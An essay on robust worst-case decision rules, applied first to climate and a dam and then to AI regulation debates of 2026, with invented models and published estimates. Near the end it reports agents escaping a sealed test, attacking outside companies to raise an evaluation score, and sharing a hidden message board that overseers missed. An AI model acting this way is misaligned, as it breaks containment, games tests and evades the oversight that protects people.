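Climate scientists can study intermediate steps too, but a small error in one step can have a large effect at the end. Weitzman uses a standard formula for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

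warming = 1.2/(1 − g)

where g measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. One study, which drew on 420,000 years of ice-core records, estimated that carbon released by warming adds 0.067 to g. If g is 0.6, warming is 3 degrees, and the addition raises it to 3.6. If g is 0.88, warming is 10 degrees, and the same addition raises it to almost 23. A measurement precise enough for the central forecast may therefore be useless for the tail.

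Data from ordinary years can also limit some parts of a worst case. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) describes work by Anderson, Brock and Sanstad that used evidence to decide how far alternatives could depart from a baseline model of economic growth and climate. But even a good record of growth at today's temperatures is little help in estimating how much an economy would lose at temperatures nobody has experienced.

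### Asking experts for probabilities

Experts can use theory, experiments and knowledge of similar systems to give probabilities for events that have never occurred. Their answers can show whether any well-informed person holds the belief that a rule depends on. But experts often disagree. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* notes that researchers have published many distributions for climate sensitivity and that it is unclear which one economists should use.

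How an analyst combines the answers can matter a lot for rare events. Suppose nine engineers give the dam a 0.1% chance of failing each year and the tenth gives it 5%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 0.59%, and the tenth engineer's answer accounts for 85% of that average. If the manager publishes only the average, readers may think the whole group is mildly worried. It would be better to show all ten answers and ask the tenth engineer for her reasons, since she may have seen a crack that the others missed.

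Track records won't easily settle the disagreement. After ten quiet years, the nine engineers' forecast has outperformed hers by the same 1.6 to 1 as before. The manager could score all ten on events that happen more often, such as jammed gates. Good forecasts of jammed gates would be some reason to trust an engineer about the dam, but the two tasks may require different knowledge.

The way experts report their estimates can also hide the extreme outcome in question. Weitzman found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in one comparison of the studies he used, had adjusted the distributions so that none gave any probability to a climate sensitivity above 10 degrees. If a planner took her baseline from that comparison, a sensitivity of 11 degrees could never appear in her worst case.

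### Near misses and similar cases

Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose the manager's staff record every spillway blockage, and one blockage in ten leads to a dam failure. A failure rate of 5% a year would then imply a blockage about every two years. The chance of seeing no blockages in ten years would be 0.7%, so a decade without one would be strong evidence against the worst case.

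The calculation depends on the share of blockages that end in failure. If half of them do, instead of one in ten, the expected number of blockages in ten years is one, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. The manager has never seen a failure, so she cannot learn the right share from her own records. A blockage that workers clear in time may mean that the dam is dangerous or that its safeguards work.

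She could also collect records from other dams. Twenty similar dams observed for ten years should have about ten failures if the hazard is 5% a year, and probably none if it is 0.1%. A statistician using these records to choose between the two hazards would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. But the other dams may be newer or stand on firmer rock, and more records from them will not show how much those differences matter.

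*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows how a cautious person can go wrong with evidence of this kind. An official must decide whether to approve a policy in her own population after researchers have studied it in another. The effect in the study population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability, and the effect in her population may differ from it by up to 1. She believes the effect in her population is zero on average.

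Suppose the study measures an effect exactly. If that effect is −2, her worst case for the policy is −3, and if it is +2, her worst case is +1. Each worst case is consistent with some belief she considered possible at the start, but together they imply an average effect of −1, which contradicts her belief that the average is zero. Before seeing the study, she would find approving the policy no worse than rejecting it, even in her worst case. But she would reject it if she planned to assume the worst separately after each possible result.

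Lim's benchmark is therefore a worst case chosen once, from the beliefs held before the data arrive. Choosing a new one after each result is acceptable only if the set of beliefs has a structure that prevents this inconsistency. The dam manager would make a similar mistake if she dismissed every good record from other dams as irrelevant and assumed that her own risk was higher than every bad record suggested. To avoid this, she should decide before looking at the records how much the other dams could differ from hers.

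### Reporting results for a range of penalties

An analyst who cannot test a penalty can still show the model's results at several values. In their April 2026 draft, Barnett and colleagues say they see little reason for outside researchers to commit to one "calibrated" value, because the penalty describes the planner's attitude to uncertainty. They show results for a baseline and two lower penalties. Their model economy has two possible one-off events, the discovery of a clean technology and the revelation of how severe climate damage is.

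| ξ | Chance that the technology arrives first | Initial emissions (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Initial research spending (share of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 9.32 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 9.01 | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 8.48 | 3.3% |

Between the first row and the last, emissions fall by 9% while research spending rises more than fivefold. Someone who thinks the 22% is too gloomy can therefore accept most of the advice on emissions but has to examine the advice on research closely. The worst case for damage also becomes more severe. Barnett and colleagues call the shift towards severe damage "quite extreme" at a penalty of 0.05 and "more modest" at 0.1.

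They then simplify the model so that only the technology's arrival is uncertain. As the penalty ξ falls, the planner expects the discovery later, and the median wait rises from 33 years to 43 at ξ = 0.1 and 66 at ξ = 0.05. At first, her greater need for a breakthrough outweighs the longer wait, and research spending rises from 0.75% of output in the baseline to 1.5% at ξ = 0.1 and 2.9% at ξ = 0.01. Spending then falls, returning to about 1.5% at ξ = 0.007.

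A mildly cautious planner and an extremely cautious one would thus spend the same amount on research, so nobody could tell from the spending alone which worst case it was based on. If the researchers had stopped at 0.05, readers might have concluded that more caution always means more research.

A range of penalties shows which recommendations depend on pessimism, but gives no reason to believe one row of the table over another.

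For a simple decision like the dam, the manager can report a break-even probability, as the town could for its flood barrier. If strengthening the dam costs 1 unit a year and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth doing when the annual hazard exceeds 1%. After ten quiet years, a statistician would still confuse a hazard of 1% with one of 0.1% about 46% of the time, so the manager has to argue whether the hazard exceeds 1% using the gate tests, the blockages, the other dams and the engineers' reasons.

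## What would an argument about AI risk have to show?

The manager of a dam can reduce her decision to whether the annual hazard exceeds 1%, and then look for evidence. Arguments about restricting AI often don't identify a threshold that evidence could check. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, relies on legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which a terrible enough outcome can justify regulation even if nobody can assign it a probability. Opponents of restriction can make the same kind of argument about a different disaster, such as a hostile government building powerful AI first.

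People who recommend a policy because of how badly things could go, without giving a probability, are using a robust rule even if they do no mathematics. The practice that follows from Good's criterion would require them to do six things:

1. State a baseline, meaning the probabilities they regard as the best available, and say whose judgement it represents.
2. State which other probabilities they take seriously, or how heavily they penalize departures from the baseline. They should also list what the imagined opponent cannot change.
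3. Count the losses from restricting AI and the losses from not restricting it, in the same units.
4. Show the worst case for the policy they recommend.
5. Ask people who had no part in the argument whether that worst case is plausible. Years without a catastrophe can hardly test it, so these judges will need other evidence.
6. Report the point at which the recommendation would change.

Even the baseline is contentious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists published estimates of the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) proves that a utilitarian planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are misspecified always adopts one person's beliefs instead of averaging everyone's. The theorem depends on its assumptions about the planner, but it is a good reason to ask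 whose probability an argument starts from.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline probability of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and the loss from a catastrophe without any restriction is 1. A government chooses a degree of restriction r between 0 (none) and 1 (a complete ban). Restriction reduces the loss from a catastrophe to 1 − r, but it also causes a loss of 0.1r² whether or not a catastrophe happens. A complete ban therefore causes a tenth as much loss as a catastrophe without restriction.

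If the probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − r) + 0.1r²

which is lowest at r = 5p. A government that trusts the 2% baseline chooses r = 0.10.

A government that doubts the baseline minimizes the robust loss instead:

0.1r² + ξ ln[0.98 + 0.02 exp((1 − r)/ξ)]

The solution has the same form, r = 5p\*, where p\* is the tilted probability for the chosen restriction. The restriction is therefore the best response to the displayed probability, so this example has a saddle point, unlike the choice of whether to build a flood barrier.

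| Penalty ξ | Cost of restriction | Robust choice of r | Displayed worst-case probability | Probability above which this r beats no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.1r² | 0.10 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1r² | 0.21 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1r² | 0.35 | 7% | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.1r² | 0.55 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.2r² | 0.42 | 17% | 8.5% |

The policy r = 0.55 is the best one only if the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Someone who advocates it therefore has to explain why 11% can't be dismissed, even if she doesn't believe that figure herself.

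If a critic shows that the probability can't exceed 5%, her policy is worse than no restriction. If he shows only that it can't exceed 6%, her policy may still beat doing nothing, but she should reduce r to 0.30 or less. If he accepts that 11% is possible but thinks 2% much more likely, he can object that at 2% her policy has an expected loss of 0.039, about twice the 0.019 of the lighter restriction that is best for the baseline.

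The last row of the table doubles the cost of restriction. The government restricts less, and the displayed probability rises from 11% to 17% because a catastrophe would do more damage, as in the town without a barrier. An advocate who admits that restriction is expensive therefore has to defend a higher probability to justify a weaker policy.

The displayed worst-case probability also depends on how severe the catastrophe is assumed to be. If we triple the loss to 3 and keep the original cost of restriction and ξ at 0.25, r rises to 0.90 and the displayed probability is only 6%, because such a heavy restriction leaves little for the opponent to damage. A near-ban can therefore have a worst case that looks mild, and a critic who accepts the 6% may still object to the assumed loss.

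### When restriction might go badly too

In the example, the government knows exactly how much harm restricting AI would do, but a real government would not know this. It might lose medical advances and economic growth, let a rival country take the lead, or concentrate power in the few companies and agencies it still allows to build advanced AI.

Suppose restriction has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of costing r², independently of whether a catastrophe happens. The average cost is still 0.1r², so a government that trusts its baseline still chooses r = 0.10. But the opponent can now raise both the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that restriction is costly. At ξ = 0.25, he raises the first from 2% to 16% and the second from 10% to 19%, and the government chooses r = 0.43 instead of 0.55.

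The opponent has nearly doubled the average cost of restriction, so this result is close to the last row of the table. The advocate must now defend two probabilities, and the break-even point depends on both. A restriction of 0.43 is better than none if a catastrophe is more than 0.43 times as likely as the costly outcome. If the probability of the costly outcome is 10%, the probability of catastrophe must exceed 4.3%. If it is 19%, the probability of catastrophe must exceed about 8%.

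More pessimism no longer always leads to more restriction. As ξ falls, r peaks just below 0.54, where both displayed probabilities already exceed 80%, so no single value of ξ supports r = 0.55. An advocate could still reach 0.55 by penalizing doubts about catastrophe less than doubts about cost, but she would have to explain why she treats them differently.

An opponent of restriction faces the same demand. If he applies ξ = 0.25 only to the cost of restriction and leaves the catastrophe at 2%, the best choice stays at about 0.10, because a light restriction puts so little at risk that pessimism about its cost barely matters. To recommend no restriction, he would need a different model of the costs, such as one in which even a small delay lets a rival take the lead.

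*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which a follower is six months behind. The leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The limit is 12.0 months if the rapid phase of AI development would take 18 months at full speed, and 11.9 months if it would take 36. Both versions assume the same lag and the same catch-up time, so they don't show how long the leader could pause if the follower were only two months behind. But they suggest that the loss from a pause could jump once the pause reaches a certain length, instead of rising smoothly like r².

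Restriction may also fail to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each step forward in capability from the danger of each month spent at a given capability. Slowing down adds months without making the steps less dangerous. If the extra time produces little or no progress in safety, a slower pace increases the total danger. In the model, a pause at the start delays the end by less than the length of the pause, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits.

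The invented example rules this out by assuming restriction always reduces the harm, much as the town's planner assumed her barrier would always hold. An advocate of restriction should list that assumption among the things the opponent could not change, and say what evidence supports it.

Some harms of uncertain AI rules, such as lost innovation, can be estimated from other industries. Gans (2024), who studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that the law would extend manufacturers' liability. An analyst could start from a figure like that, although implants are a poor guide to a technology with many more uses.

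### Economists' estimates of what is at stake

Some of the most usable numbers come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by Charles Jones of Stanford (2025). In its model, a typical American gives up some consumption for ten years to lower a one-time risk of extinction. Jones sets the risk at 1% and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, which is the figure American agencies use for safety rules.

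With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. If he values a future population the size of today's, spending rises to 29.5%. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, spending falls to 8.3%.

Jones also finds that the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is very small or if spending hardly reduces it. If we solve his equation with the other inputs unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the initial risk falls below about 0.24%. A reader can judge whether the risk is above that threshold without accepting 1% as an estimate. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said he could not name exactly the right amount to spend but thought it was far above what anyone spends now.

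To allow for uncertainty, he solved the model ten million times with different inputs. He drew the risk from a range of 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed from a range of none to all. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the cases. But each case assumes that the planner knows the inputs. A planner who doesn't know them has to choose one amount in advance, and the best amount might not be 8.1%.

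A maxmin planner facing the same ranges would spend nothing. Whatever she spent, the worst case would be a 2% risk that could not be reduced, so she would pay for no protection. Pessimism about the danger favours more spending, but pessimism about the remedy favours less. A worst-case argument for acting therefore has to limit how ineffective the remedy could be, as well as how large the danger could be.

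In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had asked a different question, which was how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. According to slides by Jones (2025), someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for growth of 10% a year. Someone more averse to risk, for whom extra consumption loses its value faster, would accept a chance of 2% or less. But if AI also halved mortality by curing diseases such as cancer, even that person would accept about 25%.

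These switching points differ by more than a factor of ten because they rest on different assumptions about tastes and medicine. Two people could agree on a 10% risk of extinction and disagree about whether to develop AI because one of them expects it to cure cancer. Arguing about the 10% would not resolve that. Restriction would also deny the medical benefits to people alive today, so an advocate of restriction cannot treat the forgone benefits as just a few more consumer goods.

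### One probability or four?

Growiec and Prettner break the probability of catastrophe into steps. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, it may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change, with probability p₄. They assume that either failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

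probability of catastrophe = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the result is 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the result is 15%. These results are similar, but the chance that AI takes over and everything goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. In the model, only a takeover produces explosive growth, because human decision-making would otherwise slow the economy. Stopping AI would therefore give up far more in the second case.

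An advocate who displays a single worst-case probability hides this difference. If she displays all four probabilities, a reader can also see which step the opponent has made worse and whether the recommended policy would affect it. Better methods for correcting an AI's goals, for example, would reduce p₄ but not p₁.

Outside judges would have little to compare the four numbers with. Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for them, and they made up their own examples to match the totals experts have given. They ask how much risk a planner would tolerate rather than predict the risk itself. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop transformative AI unless that risk could be eliminated. The planner could decide to develop it after all if satisfaction keeps rising without limit as people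 get richer.

In most of these models a catastrophe is a single event, but people may learn about the danger over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns how harmful a new technology could be. In the model, society should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If a more productive technology would also do more harm when misused, faster technical growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. An argument for delay based on this model has to state what people expect to learn while they wait and how soon.

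### Do any of the models use a worst case?

Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Growiec and Prettner all judge policies by expected welfare. They supply baselines, losses and some switching points, but they don't calculate the worst-case model behind a robust rule.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses a worst-case criterion. A lab develops a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and privately learns which is more likely as it develops the technology. Even if the lab and the regulator held the same beliefs, the lab would want to go further than the regulator would like. The regulator doesn't know what the lab will learn or how quickly, so she chooses the rule that does best under the worst possible learning process. The best rule charges the lab a fixed tax to take part, adds no further tax as development continues, and sets a hard limit on how far development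 can go. For AI, the limit could be on the computing power used in training.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also calculate a worst case for regulators who set no limit. The lab learns nothing for a while, and then can learn of danger only through bad news. The news arrives at a rate chosen so that, as long as none has come, the lab becomes just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. The resulting harm can be arbitrarily large. They call such a process "arguably natural" for technologies with extreme tail risks, where the absence of a disaster makes people more confident.

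That alarming process is the worst case under the policies Koh and Sanguanmoo reject, just as the 45% flood risk is for the town without a barrier. Under the hard limit they recommend, the worst case is that the lab learns nothing and stops at the limit. A critic may find this hard to believe of a company that constantly tests its own systems. If the lab does learn something, the regulator does at least as well as in the worst case, but another rule might have done better. Koh and Sanguanmoo partly answer this objection by letting the limit move as the regulator herself learns.

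In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the opponent can't change the initial probability that the technology is harmful. In one of their examples, gains and losses grow in proportion to the level of development, and a harmful technology also does public damage that grows with the square of that level. If we set all the coefficients to one, the limit is 8 units when the probability of harm is 10%, 98 units when it is 1%, and 998 units when it is 0.1%. They cite a survey in which forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100 on extreme AI risks. Their rule is robust to ignorance about what the lab will learn, but applying it still requires an initial probability of harm, which is the number people disagree about most.

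In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) use a worst case for a smaller decision. A designer can let an AI choose which patients receive a treatment but doesn't know whether the AI shares her goals. She knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, and she can limit both the AI's information and the share of patients it treats. She ranks her options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases.

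Suppose the treatment helps 40% of a group and harms the rest, and each success counts as 1 and each failure as −1. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. If she gives the AI unrestricted information and lets it treat 40% of the patients, the best case is 0.4 per patient, when the AI picks everyone who benefits. The worst case is −0.4, when it picks only people the treatment harms. Given just these two options, she should rely on the AI if she puts a weight of less than one half on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang show how the choice changes across all weights, so a reader can find the choice that fits her own weight. They also count the benefits the designer forgoes by not using the AI, which meets the third requirement.

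### The return of the number

People who argue from the worst case often do so because they think nobody can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes between harms that people can list but can't assign probabilities to and harms that nobody has imagined yet, and argues that advanced AI involves both. Someone persuaded by this could object that a demand for worst-case probabilities brings back the number she wanted to avoid.

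It does bring back a number, but her policy already implied one, even if nobody has calculated it. If she refuses to look at that number, she is still acting on it, and other people can't object to it. Replacing the probability with a weight, as Fudenberg and Liang do, doesn't help, because the weight acts as a probability, as it did for the flood barrier.

Her claim can also be weaker than an estimate of the probability. In the invented example, she can leave open whether the true probability is 3% or 30% and defend only the claim that a reasonable person could believe 11%. To show only that a restriction of 0.55 is better than none, she needs a probability above 5.5%. If she can't even say whether 5.5% is more credible than 0.01%, she doesn't know whether her policy is better than doing nothing. Someone who fears the costs of restriction could then use the same ignorance to argue against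 it.

Other people may quote the 11% as a forecast. An advocate can make this less likely by publishing the baseline and the break-even probability alongside the worst case. She may also have reasons for regulation that don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is, such as a legal duty or a right to be consulted. The six requirements don't apply to these reasons.

The objection is stronger for harms that nobody has imagined, because a harm missing from the baseline cannot appear in the worst case. The analyst could add a category for unlisted harms and ask how likely and severe they would have to be to change the recommendation. But she should do the same for unlisted benefits, and judges will have little evidence about either.

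An advocate who wants to rely as little as possible on the probability of a catastrophe can look for measures that cause only a small loss. In the example, a restriction of 0.10 causes a loss of 0.001 and is better than no restriction whenever that probability exceeds 1%. People who disagree about whether it is 2% or 50% can therefore all support the restriction as an improvement on doing nothing.

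## Do current arguments about AI policy show their worst cases?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is a fairly small request, since they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

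The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter warn of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, but they give no probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks they were right to be vague because it allowed people with very different fears to sign. But "a real risk" could mean 1% or 60%, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fear is reasonable.

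A small request can be justified without a precise probability. Suppose the tools cost $5 billion and would prevent a $500 billion loss if governments needed them and used them successfully. Building them is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1%. But the main drawback may not be the expense. Mowshowitz reports that many opponents expect any such mechanism to lead to international tyranny, and a signatory at OpenAI promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever". Anyone who opposes the tools for fear of a permanent pause has a worst case too, and should say how much more likely the tools would make it.

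### Probabilities behind the statement

Some of the people involved do publish probabilities. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the statement, puts about 40% on an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes Thomas's warning that his figures are "very approximate vibes" and change from day to day. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the statement too soft, writes that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. He says that if experts disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

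The comparison leaves out the harm done by closing the bridge. Drivers can usually take another road, but a ban on AI might also stop new medicines. In the invented example from the previous section, a complete ban did a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe. The best restriction was 0.10 if the probability of catastrophe was 2%, and a complete ban if it was 20% or more. Under those assumptions, experts who say 20% and experts who say 90% should recommend the same policy, and the disagreement that affects policy is between 2% and 20%. If a ban did 45% as much harm as a catastrophe, the best restriction would be only 0.22 at a probability of 20%, but still a complete ban at 90%.

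Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates how likely his own side's policy is to end in catastrophe. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, proposes an international agreement called Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own AI companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize a podcast episode about it, he and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen, but thinks every alternative is worse.

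The 15% is useful for comparing Plan A with the alternatives. If he gave the next best plan 20%, Plan A would lower the risk by five percentage points. But 15% is his ordinary estimate, and a worst-case estimate for Plan A would be higher, because it would have to allow for failures of the plan's assumptions, such as the claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

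### Amodei's worst case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improves. He gives no probability, but he does give a time frame and a damage estimate, which make his scenario easier to examine than "a real risk".

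Suppose the botnet would do $500 billion of damage, and slowing down would halve the chance of it at a cost of $50 billion in delayed benefits. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the original chance exceeds 20%. If the damage were ten times as large, the threshold would be 2%. The botnet alone therefore justifies an expensive slowdown only if it is fairly likely. Most of the case for slowing down depends on the larger damage that might follow, for which Amodei gives no figure.

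He does count losses on both sides. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and says that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He would use the extra time for research on making AI behave as intended, and believes another year or two of it could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from that November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". This is a good objection to quoting a single figure for the danger of AI, and it fits the theory of robust rules, in which each rule has its own worst case. But it means he needs to give one probability for AI built as he recommends and another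 for AI built as companies build it now. "Very small" also describes the risk if people choose well, while a worst case for his policy would include companies that cut corners and regulators who miss it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the plan needs an international agreement. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that the 14-day version Anthropic is trying would delay the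 first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would by his estimate delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

These are medians of wide distributions from Lifland's own model. Amodei would also let a government agency lengthen the waiting period, and he proposes other measures. But in September he hoped for an extra year or two, and even the longer waiting period would add only a few months. A supporter of his plan has to explain where the rest of the time would come from, or why a few months would be enough.

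Lifland also says what would change his recommendation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume research, as slowly as possible without losing to China, only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever the consequences. Readers therefore know what evidence to look for, though they could disagree about when these conditions had been met.

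### Who checks the claims

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

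METR's reviewers examined a reassuring claim in the way Good's criterion requires for an alarming one, and they were willing to reject it, though this did not mean they found the risk to be high. Nobody has reviewed the botnet scenario in the same way. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. They could check how a company trains and safeguards its models, but someone else would have to judge whether the disaster he fears is plausible.

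In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition between companies makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's position is a reason to have people without a stake in the company judge both the worst case and the remedy, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

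### What the incidents of 2026 add

Amodei bases his fear partly on an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which some of its agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked at least two other companies over the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that more capable agents, just as willing to ignore their instructions, could have caused a catastrophe.

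The incident, like the spillway gate at the dam, lets people examine one step on the way to a disaster. It is direct evidence that AI agents will sometimes attack targets nobody gave them and that a leading company can fail to contain them. Mowshowitz adds that the models had shared a makeshift message board for months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack. So the incident is also evidence of weak supervision.

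The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps. More capable agents might behave better or worse, and the people defending computer networks will also have better AI. The agents were taking a hacking test, so agents doing a company's accounts may behave differently. We also can't tell from the incident whether people could recover from a much larger attack.

How far an incident should change someone's mind about AI risk depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 90% chance of such an incident if it was. If she thought the incident had a 60% chance of happening even if AI was not heading for catastrophe, her probability of catastrophe should rise to 14%. If she gave it only a 10% chance in that case, her probability should rise to 50%. Someone who never wrote down her expectations can later choose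 figures that leave her original view intact.

Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search must be able to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger". By that standard, people who count July's incident as evidence of danger should also say in advance what a year without such an incident would show.

Senator Bernie Sanders used the incidents to demand an immediate pause. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, he warns of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people but gives no probability. He also quotes promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop if they could not keep their models safe, and argues that they have reached that point. That part of his case depends on whether the companies have met their own conditions for stopping, not on how likely a catastrophe is.

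### Possibilities that nobody can rule out

Many arguments for caution concern speed. METR (2025) noted that some economic models predict years of progress within months if AI agents automate AI research, but that people still disagree about what measurements of today's agents imply. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, published an argument that "we can't rule out" far more frequent jumps in ability, perhaps every week or day. These would be jumps like the one to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model much better at hacking than its predecessors.

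Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes a stronger claim. He expects that once companies have fully automated AI research, they will make improvements at least every 24 hours that now take three to six months. He has to show that someone could reasonably believe this. Saying only that nobody can rule out weekly jumps meets a lower standard. It gives a reason to include the scenario among the possibilities, but not to let it decide the policy.

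Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule of eliminating the worst possible outcome generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under any of four conditions: the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable; it is improbable but so terrible that preventing it still passes an ordinary cost-benefit test; the distribution of harms has a fat tail; or regulators cannot assign any probabilities.

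The first two conditions require a probability, and a fat tail is a property of a probability distribution. Only the last condition lets a regulator act without a probability. Even then, Sunstein is cautious if eliminating the danger would cost a great deal or prevent an extraordinary benefit, which he calls a "miracle" and thinks may be the mirror image of a worst case. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies a related warning from Sunstein to AI: because people dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, precaution tends to draw their attention to the harm a technology might do and away from the benefits they would forgo.

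An article in Lawfare defends maximin more directly, arguing that regulators may follow the rule when a new technology creates "a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm". "Nontrivial" is a probability threshold without a number, so one person could use it to justify regulation when the risk is one in a million, and another could use it to reject regulation when the risk is 2%.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, also considers risks whose probability regulators know only as a range, such as above 1% but under 10%. In the invented example, a maxmin planner who accepted that range would act on its upper end and choose a restriction of 0.5. That restriction is better than none only if the probability exceeds 5%. Her choice depends on the upper end, so she has to explain why it is 10% instead of 4%.

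### Losing to a rival

Opponents of slowing down often fear that another country will take the lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, winning offers little protection. An argument for restriction has the same kind of gap if it assumes that restriction always makes AI safer.

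The size of America's AI lead over China is easier to check than the danger of AI, but it depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's, and growing. If safety rules used up a tenth of it, America would still have nine times as much as China. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 describes Chinese developers as close behind the best American models, partly because they evade export controls. The company thinks stricter policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Someone who warns that a slowdown would lose the race should say whether it would reduce America's lead in computing power or in the quality of its models.

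She should also say what would happen after each outcome. Suppose slowing down reduced the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 6% but raised the chance that a rival took the lead from 20% to 30%. Slowing down would be better only if losing control was more than two and a half times as bad as falling behind. Two people who agreed on all four probabilities could still disagree about the policy because they disagreed about how a rival would use its power.

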